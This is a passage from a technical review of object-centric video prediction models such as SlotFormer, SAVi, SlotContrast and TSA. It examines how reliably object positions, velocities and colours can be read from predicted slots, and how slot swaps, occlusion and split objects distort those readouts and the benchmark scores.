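| SQAIR | 0.804 | 0.194 |
| STOVE's image model with straight-line motion | 1.348 | 0.493 |

STOVE, an object-based video model that followed DDPAE and SQAIR, has an average error of about 0.04 per frame on billiards. Removing the named velocity entries raised the error by only 10 percent on billiards and 23 percent on gravity, presumably because the unnamed entries partly replaced them. The named entries therefore help prediction somewhat, but their main benefit is that a person can read them.

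These scores measure positions, so they do not show how accurate the named velocities are. Kossen and colleagues also checked the motion using total kinetic energy, which should stay constant because their billiard balls lose no energy in collisions. They computed it from position differences in the rollouts and found that STOVE kept it steady for at least 100,000 steps, while DDPAE and SQAIR diverged within 100 frames. This check still works after tiny initial differences have grown too large for any model to match the true paths. However, all the training videos had the same total energy, which makes the constant easier to learn.

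The energy check does not transfer directly to noisy readouts because squaring a noisy velocity adds the noise variance to the result. With a position error of 0.05 on each axis and a true speed of 0.1, the average squared speed is 0.02 instead of 0.01, so the object appears to have twice its true kinetic energy. STOVE avoids this because its rollouts produce positions as explicit numbers, without a probe.

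Recent slot models again divide the slot into separate parts. *DreamSAC* (2026) splits each 128-number SAVi slot into 64 numbers for generalized coordinates and 64 for momenta. An observer therefore knows which numbers to read for motion, but still needs a probe to convert them into a velocity in units per frame. *iSEE* (2026) gives each slot an appearance part and a separate position part of four numbers, and takes motion as the change in position over one step. This velocity is easier to read, but it is noisy because it is the difference between two position estimates.

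### Masks and boxes from SlotFormer's rollouts

SlotFormer has no variables labeled as position or velocity, so Wu and colleagues evaluated its predicted motion from the decoder's output. They gave the model six frames of a CLEVRER video, rolled it out for 42 steps, decoded every predicted slot into a mask, and compared the masks and their bounding boxes with the true ones. They excluded clips in which new objects enter during the rollout.

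| Model | FG-ARI | Foreground mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| SAVi-dyn | 64.32 | 18.25 |
| SlotFormer | 63.00 | 29.81 |
| Slot-LSTM | 58.42 | 27.84 |
| G-SWM | 49.61 | 24.44 |
| OCVT | 40.87 | 20.57 |

SAVi-dyn is SAVi with a stronger, recurrent prediction module. Slot-LSTM predicts from the same slots as SlotFormer, but its Transformer reads only one frame at a time, and a recurrent network carries information between frames. G-SWM and OCVT are older models that store each object's position separately from its appearance. This makes position easier to read, but it did not make the predicted masks more accurate here.

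SAVi-dyn has the best FG-ARI but the worst mIoU, because its blurry masks spill over the background. If each mask covered its object completely, an mIoU of 18 percent would mean the masks were about 5.5 times as large as the objects. For reading out position, mIoU is more relevant than FG-ARI.

SlotFormer's mIoU of 29.81 is also low in absolute terms. A square mask of the right size would get this score if it were shifted sideways from a square object by 54 percent of its width. A second measure is the percentage of true objects whose bounding box overlaps a predicted box with an intersection over union of at least one half. SlotFormer averaged 53.14 percent over the rollout, so its boxes missed nearly half of the objects. CLEVRER's objects are small and the frames are only 64 pixels wide, so an error of a few pixels is enough to fail this test.

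PSNR would have given a different ranking. On OBJ3D, PredRNN, a video model that does not represent objects separately, had a better PSNR than SlotFormer (33.68 against 32.40). PSNR is based on pixel error, so blurry predictions can score well when an object's position is uncertain. SlotFormer was clearly better on LPIPS, at 0.08 against 0.12 (lower is better). Its images are worse than the baselines' in the first steps because its decoder works from pretrained slots. Its advantage appears later in the rollout.

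Wu and colleagues also looked at which past slots the Transformer attends to when it predicts a slot. They weighted the decoded picture of each past slot by its attention in the last layer and summed the results. In one OBJ3D clip, a purple cube has just struck a purple sphere and is about to hit a yellow one. The prediction for the cube drew on the earlier collision and on the yellow sphere, while the prediction for a red cylinder that touched nothing drew only on the cylinder itself. Another object hid most of the yellow sphere in the last observed frame, and the sphere's prediction drew on earlier frames where it was visible. A reviewer could use such maps to look for the objects that influenced a predicted slot, but the maps were less clear on CLEVRER and cover only one layer of the network.

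### Answers about what will happen

Masks show where a predicted object is, but a reviewer often wants to know whether an event will happen, such as a cup hitting a plate. CLEVRER includes predictive questions like this, and Wu and colleagues answered them with Aloe, a Transformer that reads slots together with the words of a question. Aloe answered 87.3 percent of the predictive questions correctly when given only the slots of the observed frames and 93.3 percent when given SlotFormer's predicted slots, which removed almost half of the errors. Accuracy per answer option rose from 93.1 to 96.5 percent. VRDP, which runs a physics engine on objects found by a detector trained with labels, reached 89.2 percent per question.

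In one example, the question is whether a green object will hit a purple cylinder. SlotFormer's rollout shows the green object striking a brown cylinder at step 13, which leads to the collision with the purple cylinder at step 29. A reviewer can therefore check a correct answer against a sequence of pictures. But the answers come from a 12-layer Transformer trained on labeled questions, a much larger readout than a probe with one hidden layer. Its accuracy shows that the predicted slots contain useful information about collisions, but not that the information is easy to read. Aloe was much weaker on counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without a certain object, and answered 73.8 percent of them correctly without SlotFormer's rollouts.

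Gains were smaller on Physion, where the task is to predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one. SlotFormer's readout was right in 65.2 percent of cases with the observed frames alone and 67.1 percent with the rollout, compared with 74.7 percent for people. The accuracy of RPIN, a model that receives the true bounding boxes of the observed frames, rose from 62.8 to 63.8 percent. SlotFormer's accuracy ranged by scenario from 77.3 percent for objects that support one another to 55.6 percent for dominoes, which is only slightly better than chance if the two answers are equally common.

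The contact readout has to work for any slot order. Wu and colleagues found that joining all the slots into one long vector and applying a single layer gave worse results, because the output changed with the order. They therefore joined the slots two at a time, applied the same layer to every pair, and took the maximum over all pairs and all time steps. If the layer produces a single score, this is

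$$z = \max_{t,\,i,\,j}\left(u \cdot s_i^t + w \cdot s_j^t + b\right)$$

where $s_i^t$ is slot i at time t, and $u$, $w$ and $b$ are learned. Six slots form 15 pairs at each step. An observer can see which pair and which moment produced the maximum, and check whether the pair is really the red and the yellow object.

If the layer is linear, as the description suggests, each pair's score is the sum of one term from each slot. Such a sum cannot express the distance between two objects, because whether the red object's position counts as close depends on where the yellow one is. The readout can then detect a contact only if the individual slots already contain information about it, which is possible because the slots exchange information through attention when the model predicts them. A small network with a hidden layer, applied to each pair, would not have this restriction.

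The readout also overfitted badly when Wu and colleagues trained it on whole videos of 150 frames. They attribute this to errors that accumulate during the rollout and leave artifacts in the later predicted slots, which a readout can memorize. Training the readout on only the first 75 frames solved the problem and also improved the baselines. Since the model used every third frame and observed the first 45, the first 75 frames contain 15 observed steps and 10 predicted ones, while the whole video contains 35 predicted steps. SlotFormer was also trained on rollouts of 10 steps. Rollout quality mattered as well. When they trained the dynamics model with teacher forcing instead of rollouts, the gain fell from 1.9 points to 0.2.

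On PHYRE, the readout was a classifier that judged from the predicted slots whether an attempt would succeed. The score, AUCCESS, rewards solving a puzzle in few attempts. SlotFormer scored 82.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1 over ten test splits, and a classifier that saw only SAVi's slots for the first frame scored 80.7. The simulated future therefore adds little to what the classifier can infer from the starting arrangement. Methods that received true object masks or boxes scored up to 86.2.

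The PHYRE setup also shows that a readout depends on the encoder having found the object at all. On the original white background, SAVi usually missed light-colored objects, among them the green ball that the goal concerns. Wu and colleagues changed the background to black. (On CLEVRER they had to modify SAVi because it could miss late arrivals.)

### What the image loss preserves

As described earlier, SlotFormer's image loss helps predicted slots keep an object's color and shape but has little effect on its motion. The slot loss penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they change the decoded image. The image loss penalizes only errors that change the image, so it helps preserve the properties that the decoder draws.

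Motion probably gains less from the image loss because pixel error is a poor guide to position. If a predicted ball and the true ball do not overlap, moving the predicted one slightly closer barely changes the pixel error, so the loss gives little indication of which way to move it. Wu and colleagues observed this smaller gain but gave no numbers for it, and they measured the image loss on OBJ3D, which has no labeled masks to test the observation against.

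Color and shape readouts from predicted slots warrant more caution on Physion and PHYRE, where SlotFormer was trained without the image loss, than on OBJ3D or CLEVRER, especially late in a rollout. If a predicted cup turns from red to brown, the cause might be a weakness in how the dynamics model was trained, and the predicted path might still be correct.

### Why a probe for encoded slots can fail on predicted ones

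The most convenient way to read a predicted future is to train a probe on encoded slots, whose frames have labels, and apply it to the predicted slots in the rollout. The slot loss encourages predicted slots to resemble encoded ones, and newer models such as *Slot-MPC* (2026) also train their predictors with a loss of this kind, alongside a frame loss. However, a predicted slot can be close to the encoded slot in squared distance and still give a different probe reading.

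Suppose a linear probe reads size from one slot entry whose standard deviation across encoded slots is 0.01. To recover a size with a standard deviation of 1, the probe multiplies the entry by 100. A prediction error of 0.02 in that entry adds 0.0004 to the squared distance, which barely changes a slot loss that also covers the other 127 entries, but it shifts the size readout by 2, or two standard deviations. If the entry had a standard deviation of 1, the same error would shift the readout by only 0.02.

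Uncertain futures cause a different failure. Suppose a ball lands on the tip of a wedge and is equally likely to roll left or right. SlotFormer predicts one future, and the slot that minimizes the expected squared error is the average of the "left" and "right" slots. A linear position probe would place the ball in the middle, where it will not be. A nonlinear probe would not have been trained on such averaged slots, so its output could be arbitrary.

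Both problems grow with the length of the rollout, because each step builds on slots that are already slightly wrong. The natural remedy is to train the probe on predicted slots, with labels from the true future frames, as Wu and colleagues did for contact on Physion. This can raise accuracy, but the probe can also learn to correct the model's errors. If the dynamics model always predicts that balls roll 10 percent too slowly, the probe can learn to add the missing distance. Its output then forecasts the ball's position more accurately but no longer shows the position the model predicted. A reviewer who wants to find the model's errors before a robot acts on its predictions needs the uncorrected readout.

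Predicting less can limit the problem. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) notes that object-centric predictors commonly update the full content of every slot at each step. It instead holds a set of slots fixed throughout a prediction and predicts only their masks. A color probe would then read the same vector at every future step, and position would come from the predicted masks. However, a fixed slot cannot represent a change in the object itself, such as a cup breaking.

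### Newer models that report errors per object

*MOSH-WM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares slot predictors by object-level errors. Its own model uses a frozen SAVi as its encoder but does not predict motion from the slot vectors. It assigns each pixel to the slot with the largest share, condenses each slot's pixels into a position-like vector, and takes the change in that vector between frames as a momentum. A learned energy function then guides how the two evolve. The position-like vector passes through a small learned network, so it cannot be read directly as a coordinate.

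Each model received six frames of OBJ3D, and its predictions for the next 30 were compared with the true frames. To measure positions, both sets of frames were run through the same frozen SAVi, and the centers of the objects it found were compared.

| Model | Position error, averaged over the rollout | Position error in the last frame | Velocity error | Error in distance between objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
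| MOSH-WM | 0.00473 | 0.00957 | 0.00127 | 0.00592 |
| SlotFormer | 0.00559 | 0.01057 | 0.00160 | 0.00696 |
| SAVi-dyn | 0.00597 | 0.01098 | 0.00136 | 0.00717 |

The velocity errors are about a quarter of the average position errors. If position errors in neighboring frames were independent, the velocity errors would be 1.4 times the position errors. The predicted path evidently drifts smoothly away from the true one, so most of the error cancels when neighboring positions are subtracted. Velocity from a rollout may therefore be less noisy than velocity from observed frames, though it can still be wrong. SAVi-dyn has a lower velocity error than SlotFormer but a higher position error, so the two measures can rank models differently.

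These figures are a limited guide to readout accuracy. Most objects in OBJ3D start at rest, so averaging over all objects hides the error on the few that move. Wang and colleagues report single training runs, so differences of 10 to 15 percent could partly reflect chance. They measure error against SAVi's output on the true frames rather than the simulator's record, which misses any error SAVi makes on both true and predicted frames. Their retrained SlotFormer also had a worse LPIPS score (0.114 over 30 frames) than Wu and colleagues had reported (0.080 over 44 frames). The two groups may compute the score differently, or the retrained model may be weaker than the original.

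Decoding predicted slots into frames and encoding those frames again can avoid the shift between encoded and predicted slots. If the decoded frames look like the training frames, a probe trained on encoded slots receives the kind of slots it was trained on. But re-encoding can also hide or add errors. A variant of MOSH-WM that re-encoded its state during the rollout had a slot error of 0.070 at 30 steps, compared with 0.026 when the model carried its state forward.

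Wang and colleagues used STEVE's slots to measure how far predicted slots drift from encoded ones on Physion. The mean squared error was 0.0126 after one step, 0.0290 after ten and 0.0422 after thirty. After thirty steps, it was 0.0683 for scenes with draped cloth and 0.0278 for scenes where objects support one another. Testing a probe only on the first predicted step, or only on the easier scenes, would overstate its reliability.

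A final position error does not show whether a model made one early mistake or many small ones. *Soft Geometric Inductive Bias for Object Centric Dynamics* (2025) uses two scores to separate these cases. One is the usual root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true trajectories. The other measures how far each prediction is from the state the simulator produces by advancing the model's previous prediction one step. If a ball starts 2 centimeters too far left and then moves correctly, the trajectory error stays at 2 centimeters or grows, while the one-step error is close to zero.

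Applying the one-step score to a slot model would require reading every object's complete state, including its velocity, from the predicted slots and loading it into the simulator. With the velocity errors that Sood and Lee measured, the simulator would start each step from a badly wrong state, and the score would mostly measure the readout.

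## When an object changes slot

Subtracting the positions read from a slot in two consecutive frames gives an object's velocity only if the slot held the same object in both. Suppose one ball moves from x = 1.0 to 1.1 and another from 3.0 to 2.9, and they swap slots between the two frames. The subtraction then gives velocities of 1.9 and −1.9 per frame instead of 0.1 and −0.1.

| | Position in first frame | Position in second frame | Velocity by slot index | True velocity of the ball it first held |
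|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Slot 2 | 3.0 | 1.1 | -1.9 | -0.1 |

A scorer that matches slots to balls afresh in every frame finds no position error, because each frame contains the right positions. The velocities are 19 times too large, but they still add up to zero, as the true ones do, so for balls of equal mass a check on total momentum would also miss the swap. A check on kinetic energy would catch it, because the energy appears 361 times too high. A scorer that kept the pairing from the first frame would also catch it, because each slot is now 1.8 away from its ball.

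### How swaps arise

Swaps are most common when Slot Attention runs on each frame separately, because the random starting slots make an object equally likely to end up in any slot. With seven slots, an object stays in the same slot from one frame to the next only one time in seven.

The reconstruction loss does not penalize objects changing slots. The decoder sums the slots' pictures, so swapping the objects in two slots leaves the image and the loss unchanged. SAVi avoids most swaps because each slot starts from its own previous value, but its loss does not penalize the remaining swaps.

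Starting each slot from its previous value keeps it on the same object as long as the slot resembles that object more than it resembles any other. When two similar objects pass close to each other, both slots match both objects about equally well, and small differences determine which slot takes which object.

Full occlusion is harder, because the object has no features left in the image. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. Competition between slots pushes the kayaker's slot onto the visible hull, and the hull's features overwrite what the slot had stored. When the kayaker reappears, his original slot no longer matches his features, so another slot binds to him.

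The weighted mean in Slot Attention helps explain why a slot cannot stay unchanged while its object is hidden. Suppose a hidden cup's slot gets only 1 percent of each of 50 plate features and nothing else. Dividing by the total turns these shares into weights that add up to one, so the slot receives the plate's average feature at full strength. The recurrent unit that follows can dampen this update, but its input does not directly show how small the slot's share was. The same problem arises when an object leaves the picture and returns, usually after a longer gap.

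### Per-frame scores and whole-video scores

The CATER scores given earlier, 7.3 percent for Slot Attention run frame by frame and 92.8 percent for SAVi, are FG-ARI computed over whole videos. Kipf and colleagues took the Slot Attention score from *SIMONe* (Kabra, Zoran and colleagues, 2021), which also reports single-frame scores for the same models.

| Model on CATER | FG-ARI per frame | FG-ARI over the video |
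|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 92.3 | 7.3 |
| MONet | 93.7 | 41.2 |
| S-IODINE | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| SIMONe | not reported | 91.8 |

Slot Attention segments individual frames about as well as SAVi segments whole videos, so 85.0 of the 85.5 points between the two models correspond to Slot Attention's failure to keep objects in the same slots. This split is approximate, because the per-frame score varied by 7.6 points (one standard deviation) across training runs and Kipf and colleagues did not report one for SAVi. Even so, better segmentation probably accounts for almost none of the gap.

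A short calculation supports this. Suppose a model segments every frame perfectly but assigns objects to slots at random in each one. With equally large objects and as many slots as objects, the pixel pairs it groups correctly beyond chance all lie within a single frame. Over T frames, the expected score is roughly

$$\text{FG-ARI} \approx \frac{1}{T}$$

For 16 frames, the clip length Kabra and colleagues used in another experiment, this gives 6.3 percent, and spare slots raise it slightly. A score of 7.3 percent is therefore about what perfect masks with random slot assignments would get.

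MONet loses less of its score because it segments regions one after another with a network that uses no random sampling, so similar frames often give a similar order. On Objects Room, its score fell only from 88.6 to 86.5 percent, while Slot Attention's fell from 78.4 to 6.6 percent. S-IODINE, which refines its slots from frame to frame, segments single frames worse than Slot Attention but keeps objects in the same slots much more reliably.

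The same pattern appears in real footage. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, compared a model that processes each frame separately with SlotContrast, a video model described below. They used YouTube-VIS, a collection of unscripted online videos. On single frames, the frame-by-frame model scored 41.7 and SlotContrast scored 41.9, but over whole videos they scored 12.1 and 32.1 (ARI, including the background). Someone choosing a model for velocity readouts would see almost no difference between the two in the single-frame scores.

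### Carrying slots forward

SAVi's remedy, starting each frame from the previous frame's slots, also takes the least computation. ObjectZero, the planning agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026), applies the same remedy to encoders made for still images.

SAVi also passes the slots through a learned prediction step, which may not matter much for keeping identity. Li and colleagues removed this step from SlotContrast, so that each frame started from an exact copy of the previous slots. On YouTube-VIS, the whole-video ARI was 33.0 without the step and 32.1 with it, and this difference is within the variation between runs. They conclude that keeping objects in their slots depends on matching rather than on predicting motion. This conclusion applies only to identity, since a rollout into unobserved frames still needs a model of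 motion.

Hints about where objects are in the first frame help further. With segmentation masks as hints, Kipf and colleagues raised SAVi's whole-video score on CATER from 92.8 to 97.9 percent. On MOVi, a dataset of colliding simple shapes, a single point at each object's center worked as well as a full mask. Random errors in the points' positions did not hurt performance up to about 20 percent of the average object size. Beyond that, mIoU fell faster than FG-ARI, which suggests that slots were losing the objects the hints had assigned to them.

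A hint in the first frame does not help with objects that appear later. In *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024) started SAM 2, a tracker trained on labeled videos, from the objects in the first frame. Its mean best overlap (mBO), the average of each true mask's best intersection over union with any predicted mask, was 46.3 for objects present at the start and 7.8 for those that appeared later.

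Kabra and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Their model, SIMONe, uses one vector per object for the whole clip, so an object cannot change vector between frames. A probe given an object's vector and the time predicted the object's position with an $R^2$ of 0.87, compared with 0.71 without the time. The vectors of the other objects in the scene gave an $R^2$ just below zero, so the position was stored in the object's own vector. But SIMONe needs all frames of the clip at once, and Kabra and colleagues expect it to struggle when motion is hard to predict.

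### Matching slots again after each frame

Another option is to let the order change and then restore it. The Hungarian algorithm can pair the slots of one frame with those of the next by similarity, without labels. In the two-ball example, the total displacement is 0.2 if the slots are paired as swapped and 3.8 if they are paired in their original order. The algorithm returns the swapped pairing because its total is smaller, and subtraction then gives the correct +0.1 and -0.1.

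Matching objects between frames by distance alone fails when they cross. Suppose one ball moves from 1.95 to 2.05 while the other moves from 2.05 to 1.95. Matching by distance pairs each ball with the other's new position, which gives both a velocity of zero. Comparing the full slot vectors can avoid this if the balls differ in color or shape.

Li and colleagues' method, Grounded Correspondence, finds new slots in every frame, starting them at image patches whose DINOv2 features resemble those of their neighbors but not the average of the whole image. It then reorders the slots by Hungarian matching of their vectors across frames, with no learned parameters for time. Compared with earlier methods, it raised ARI by 15.7 points on MOVi-D and 6.8 on MOVi-E, two synthetic datasets of household objects, and its results on real videos were competitive but not clearly better. These gains reflect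 the new starting points as well as the matching. SlotContrast's ARI on YouTube-VIS rose from 32.1 to 34.6 when Li and colleagues gave it the new starting points and cut its attention rounds to one per frame, from three in the first frame and two in later ones.

Matching slots between consecutive frames is not enough to track an object through an occlusion. While the cup is hidden, no slot in the new frame represents it, but the algorithm still pairs its old slot with one of the new ones.

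### The SlotContrast objective

SlotContrast, the model that Manasyan and colleagues introduced, makes a swap costly during training. Like SAVi, it carries slots forward from frame to frame, but it reconstructs DINOv2 features instead of pixels. Its additional loss compares every slot in frame t-1 with the slots in frame t. Write $s_t^{i,j}$ for slot i of video j. The loss for one slot is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\text{sim}(s_{t-1}^{i,j},\, s_t^{i,j})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{(k,b) \neq (i,j)} \exp\left(\text{sim}(s_{t-1}^{i,j},\, s_t^{k,b})/\tau\right)}$$

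where sim is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.1, and the sum runs over all other slots of all videos in the training batch. The loss is low when a slot resembles its own next value and differs from every other slot.

Suppose the batch contains only the two balls, and a slot vector has a similarity of 0.9 to the vector for the same ball in the next frame and 0.2 to the vector for the other ball. The loss for each slot is -(0.9 - 0.2)/0.1 = -7 if the balls keep their slots and +7 if they swap. The reconstruction loss is the same in both cases.

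SlotContrast starts every video from the same learned vectors, one per slot. If its loss compared slots only within a video, each slot could stay distinct by keeping a trace of its starting vector, whatever object it held. The loss also pushes apart slots from different videos. Slot 3 of one video and slot 3 of another share that trace, so pushing them apart favors information about the objects themselves. The reconstruction loss is still necessary because it makes each slot describe the region it covers.

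Manasyan and colleagues tested the objective on MOVi-C, whose scenes contain up to 11 textured household objects. VideoSAUR, an earlier video model, learns by predicting how similar features are across frames.

| Model on MOVi-C | FG-ARI per frame | FG-ARI over the video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss only | 64.0 | 49.7 | 14.3 |
| VideoSAUR | 75.5 | 64.8 | 10.7 |
| SlotContrast | 75.1 | 69.3 | 5.8 |

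VideoSAUR is slightly ahead on single frames and clearly behind over whole videos. Adding the contrastive loss to the reconstruction-only model raised its whole-video score by 19.6 points. Of these, 11.1 came with better segmentation of single frames, and 8.5 came from a smaller drop between the single-frame and whole-video scores. When Manasyan and colleagues restricted the contrastive loss to comparing slots from the same video, the whole-video score reached only 54.8.

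The gains were much smaller on MOVi-E (3.1 points) and YouTube-VIS (2.7 points). Full occlusion also remained difficult. On MOVi-C clips where objects disappear completely, mBO for those objects rose only from 16 to 21 percent.

More stable slots can also improve rollouts, which fits the earlier point that SlotFormer's slot loss trains it to copy the encoder's swaps. Manasyan and colleagues trained SlotFormer on slots from the reconstruction-only model and on slots from SlotContrast, then scored the masks it predicted for future frames. On MOVi-C, FG-ARI was 50.7 with the reconstruction-only slots and 63.8 with the SlotContrast slots, but on MOVi-E there was almost no difference (70.6 and 70.5). Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* that SlotContrast removed the need for Hungarian matching in their world model. They judge slots by whole-video scores,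 and planning success rose with those scores.

### Temporal Slot Activation

Nguyen and colleagues trace the kayaker's lost identity to the rule that every slot updates and takes part in decoding in every frame. Their method, Temporal Slot Activation (TSA), gives slot k an activation score $\alpha_{k,t}$ between 0 and 1 in each frame. Slot Attention first computes a candidate $\tilde s_{k,t}$, and the score determines how much of it the slot accepts:

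$$s_{k,t} = s_{k,t-1} + \alpha_{k,t}\left(\tilde s_{k,t} - s_{k,t-1}\right)$$

The same score scales the slot's share in the decoder. If $z_{k,n,t}$ measures how well slot k matches position n of the output, the share is

$$A_{k,n,t} = \frac{\alpha_{k,t} \exp(z_{k,n,t})}{\sum_j \alpha_{j,t} \exp(z_{j,n,t})}$$

A slot with a score near zero keeps its old content and contributes nothing to the picture. A small network computes the score from the candidate and a running memory of the slot's past, without labels for which objects are visible. One penalty discourages high scores, and another discourages scores in the middle of the range. The second penalty is important when an object stays hidden for a long time. After 20 hidden frames, a slot with a score of 0.05 retains only 36 percent of its original content ($0.95^{20} = 0.36$), while a slot with a score of 0.01 retains 82 percent.

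Nguyen and colleagues used HOTA, a tracking score that combines how well a model finds objects with how consistently it follows them. On OVIS, a set of crowded real videos of up to 500 frames with heavy occlusion, TSA scored 36.2 and the best earlier method scored 8.1. The gap was much smaller on MOVi-C (34.9 versus 33.9) and MOVi-E (27.8 versus 27.5), whose short synthetic clips contain few long occlusions.

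The scores by length of disappearance complicate the OVIS result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that preserving hidden objects works. These scores come from a single training run.

| Longest disappearance | TSA | SmoothSA, the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Never hidden | 36.6 | 7.2 |
| 1 to 10 frames | 30.3 | 4.7 |
| 11 to 20 frames | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| More than 20 frames | 23.7 | 3.7 |

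TSA is about five times better even on objects that never disappear, so most of its advantage must come from something other than how it handles hidden objects. One source may be the penalty on high scores, which switches off surplus slots that would otherwise compete for visible objects and duplicate them. Without that penalty, HOTA stayed at 7.5. TSA does handle hidden objects better, but by less than the headline result implies. It loses 35 percent of its score between the first row and the last, while SmoothSA loses 49 percent.

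The activation score helps most when it controls both the decoder and the slot update. In the same kind of single-run test, HOTA rose from 7.4 to 7.9 when the score controlled only the decoder, to 21.2 when it controlled only the slot update, and to 39.4 when it controlled both.

### Finding a swap without labels

Someone inspecting a live scene has no true objects to match the slots against, but can compare slots between frames. Manasyan and colleagues' loss uses the cosine similarity between every slot in one frame and every slot in the next. In a stable video, each slot is most similar to its own value in the next frame. In the two-ball example, slot 1 would have a similarity of 0.2 to its own next value and 0.9 to slot 2's, which indicates a swap.

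Li and colleagues summarize this comparison in a single number, the Hungarian Identity Ratio. They match the slots of consecutive frames by similarity and compute the share that match the same slot in the next frame. A ratio below 1 means that some slots have changed places. On YouTube-VIS, the ratio was 1.0 when the model started each frame from the previous frame's slots, and lower when it found new slots in every frame.

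A ratio of 1.0 does not prove that every object has kept its slot. The model with that ratio scored only 33.0 in whole-video ARI, well below the 41.9 that SlotContrast reached on single frames. One reason may be that a slot can change objects gradually. The kayaker's slot turns into the hull's slot over several frames, and at each step it resembles its own previous value more than it resembles any other slot. Comparing a slot with its value from before an occlusion, as well as with its previous value, is therefore safer. The test is also weaker for SlotContrast, which trains directly on the similarity between a slot's consecutive values.

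Masks and decoded pictures provide a separate check. A slot's mask may suddenly jump across the image, or its picture may change from a red cup to a white plate. A velocity of 1.9 when the neighboring frames show 0.1 is also a strong warning. If two identical balls swap slots while crossing, color and shape don't reveal the swap, and only the smoothness of their paths can.

Models that preserve hidden objects can cause false alarms. Suppose a ball moves at 0.1 per frame and disappears behind a box for ten frames. If its slot is frozen, the position readout stays where the ball vanished and the velocity readout is zero. When the ball reappears, the position jumps by 1.1 in a single frame, which looks like a swap although the slot still holds the same ball. In TSA, the activation score separates the two cases, because it drops close to zero while the object is hidden and rises when the object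 returns. A reviewer can also take a low score as a sign that the slot's position is the last one observed and may be out of date.

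## When one object is split across slots

A slot can track the same object for a whole video and still give a wrong reading, because part of the object may be in another slot or the slot may also hold something else. An object is divided when several slots each hold one part of it, and duplicated when several slots each describe all of it. A merged slot holds two objects, and a mixed slot holds an object and some background. Published probe scores do not separate these faults, so most of the interpretations in the next few paragraphs are inferences from how masks and probes work.

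### What a probe returns

Suppose a red cube 0.8 units wide is centered at 1.0 on the horizontal axis. If one slot holds its left half and another its right half, the centers of the two masks lie at 0.8 and 1.2. A probe trained on slots that hold whole objects would probably return the same two positions. Both color readings would be right. The shape readings are less certain, since half a cube looks like a narrow block and half a sphere looks like nothing in the probe's training images. Someone relying on the probe would infer two red objects 0.4 apart, neither at the cube's actual position.

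Averaging the two positions gives 1.0 only because the halves are equal. If the left slot held three quarters of the cube, the mask centers would be 0.9 and 1.3, and their average would be 1.1. Weighting each center by the area of its mask gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1.3 = 1.0, and the result is the same wherever the border runs. If the border shifts during a video from the middle of a resting cube to the three-quarter mark, both readings rise by 0.1 and both slots appear to move right. The weighted position stays at 1.0, but to compute it, an observer must first work out that the two slots belong together.

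A probe trained on data where objects are often split across slots may learn to correct for the split. Its labels give the cube's true center, so if it can distinguish a left half from a right half, it can add 0.2 to one position and subtract 0.2 from the other. It then reads 1.0 from both slots, and the split looks like a duplicate.

When two slots duplicate the cube, both give the correct readings of 1.0, red and cube, but the cube is counted twice. Readouts from masks are less reliable, because the decoder gives each copy about half of every cube pixel. An earlier section recommended removing shared background by keeping only the pixels where a slot's share exceeds one half, but here that rule can remove the cube from both slots. Adding up the masks of nearly identical slots before applying the threshold avoids this.

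Suppose one slot holds the red cube at 1.0 and an equally large blue sphere at 3.0. The center of its mask is at 2.0, where there is no object. Mixing CLEVR's red and blue in equal parts gives an RGB value of about (108, 55, 125), which is closer to CLEVR's gray than to any of its other colors, so a readout that averages color over the mask reports a gray object. A probe outputs only one position and one color, so it can be right about at most one of the two objects. If it can't predict which object the matching will choose, the output with the lowest expected squared error is again the midpoint.

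*Supplementary Material for Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, by Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, lists predictions that look very much like this. They come from a label-trained model, for a crowded CLEVR scene of ten objects. Two are identical small blue metal spheres, at (0.33, 2.72) and (-1.50, -0.34). After five rounds of attention, the model gets the categories of all ten objects right, but it places the spheres at (-0.71, 1.24) and (-0.55, 1.04). Both predictions are within 0.16 of the midpoint between the true positions, (-0.59, 1.19), and at least 1.68 from the spheres they represent. The likeliest explanation is that two slots each draw on both spheres. Identical looks are not enough to cause this, because in a scene of four objects the same model placed two identical, partly overlapping blue cylinders within 0.36 and 0.04 of their true positions. Locatello and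 colleagues attribute the errors in crowded scenes to poorer segmentation.

A mixed slot distorts estimates from the mask more than estimates from a probe. If the cube covers 100 pixels and its slot's mask also includes 300 pixels of floor centered at 2.0, the mask's center moves from 1.0 to 1.75. Thresholding the mask does not help when the floor pixels have high mask values. A trained probe can learn to ignore the floor, which fits the probe results of Dittadi and colleagues.

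### Why surplus slots go unscored

One-to-one matching gives each true object one slot and leaves out the remaining slots, as it did with the third slot in the cube-and-sphere example. It pairs the divided cube with one of its halves, and the other half is not scored. Suppose every object in a dataset were divided like this cube, with positions spread evenly from -3 to 3. The average squared error would be 0.04 and the variance of the positions 3, so $R^2$ would be 1 - 0.04/3, or 0.987. Color accuracy would be 100 percent, even though an observer would count twice as many objects as there are.

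Mask-based scores detect some of these faults. The table gives calculated values for a scene of six objects of equal size with a single fault, assuming that each pixel goes to the slot with the largest share. Mean best overlap (mBO) uses only the slot that overlaps each object most.

| Fault | FG-ARI | Mean best overlap | Objects with a correct paired color |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object divided into equal halves | 94.8 | 91.7 | 6 of 6 |
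| One object duplicated, with one copy slightly ahead at every pixel | 100 | 100 | 6 of 6 |
| Two objects merged | 82.4 | 83.3 | 5 of 6, barring a lucky guess |
| One object mixed with three times its area of background | 100 | 87.5 | 6 of 6 |

Merging objects lowers FG-ARI far more than dividing one does, and no column shows the duplicate. Detecting it requires a score that counts extra predictions, such as average precision or the color precision reported for AdaSlot, the model from *Adaptive Slot Attention*. Without labels, an observer can compare the slots. Duplicates have nearly equal vectors and decode to nearly the same image. The parts of a divided object have masks that touch and move together, but this sign is weaker because the same is true of a cup and the tray it stands on.

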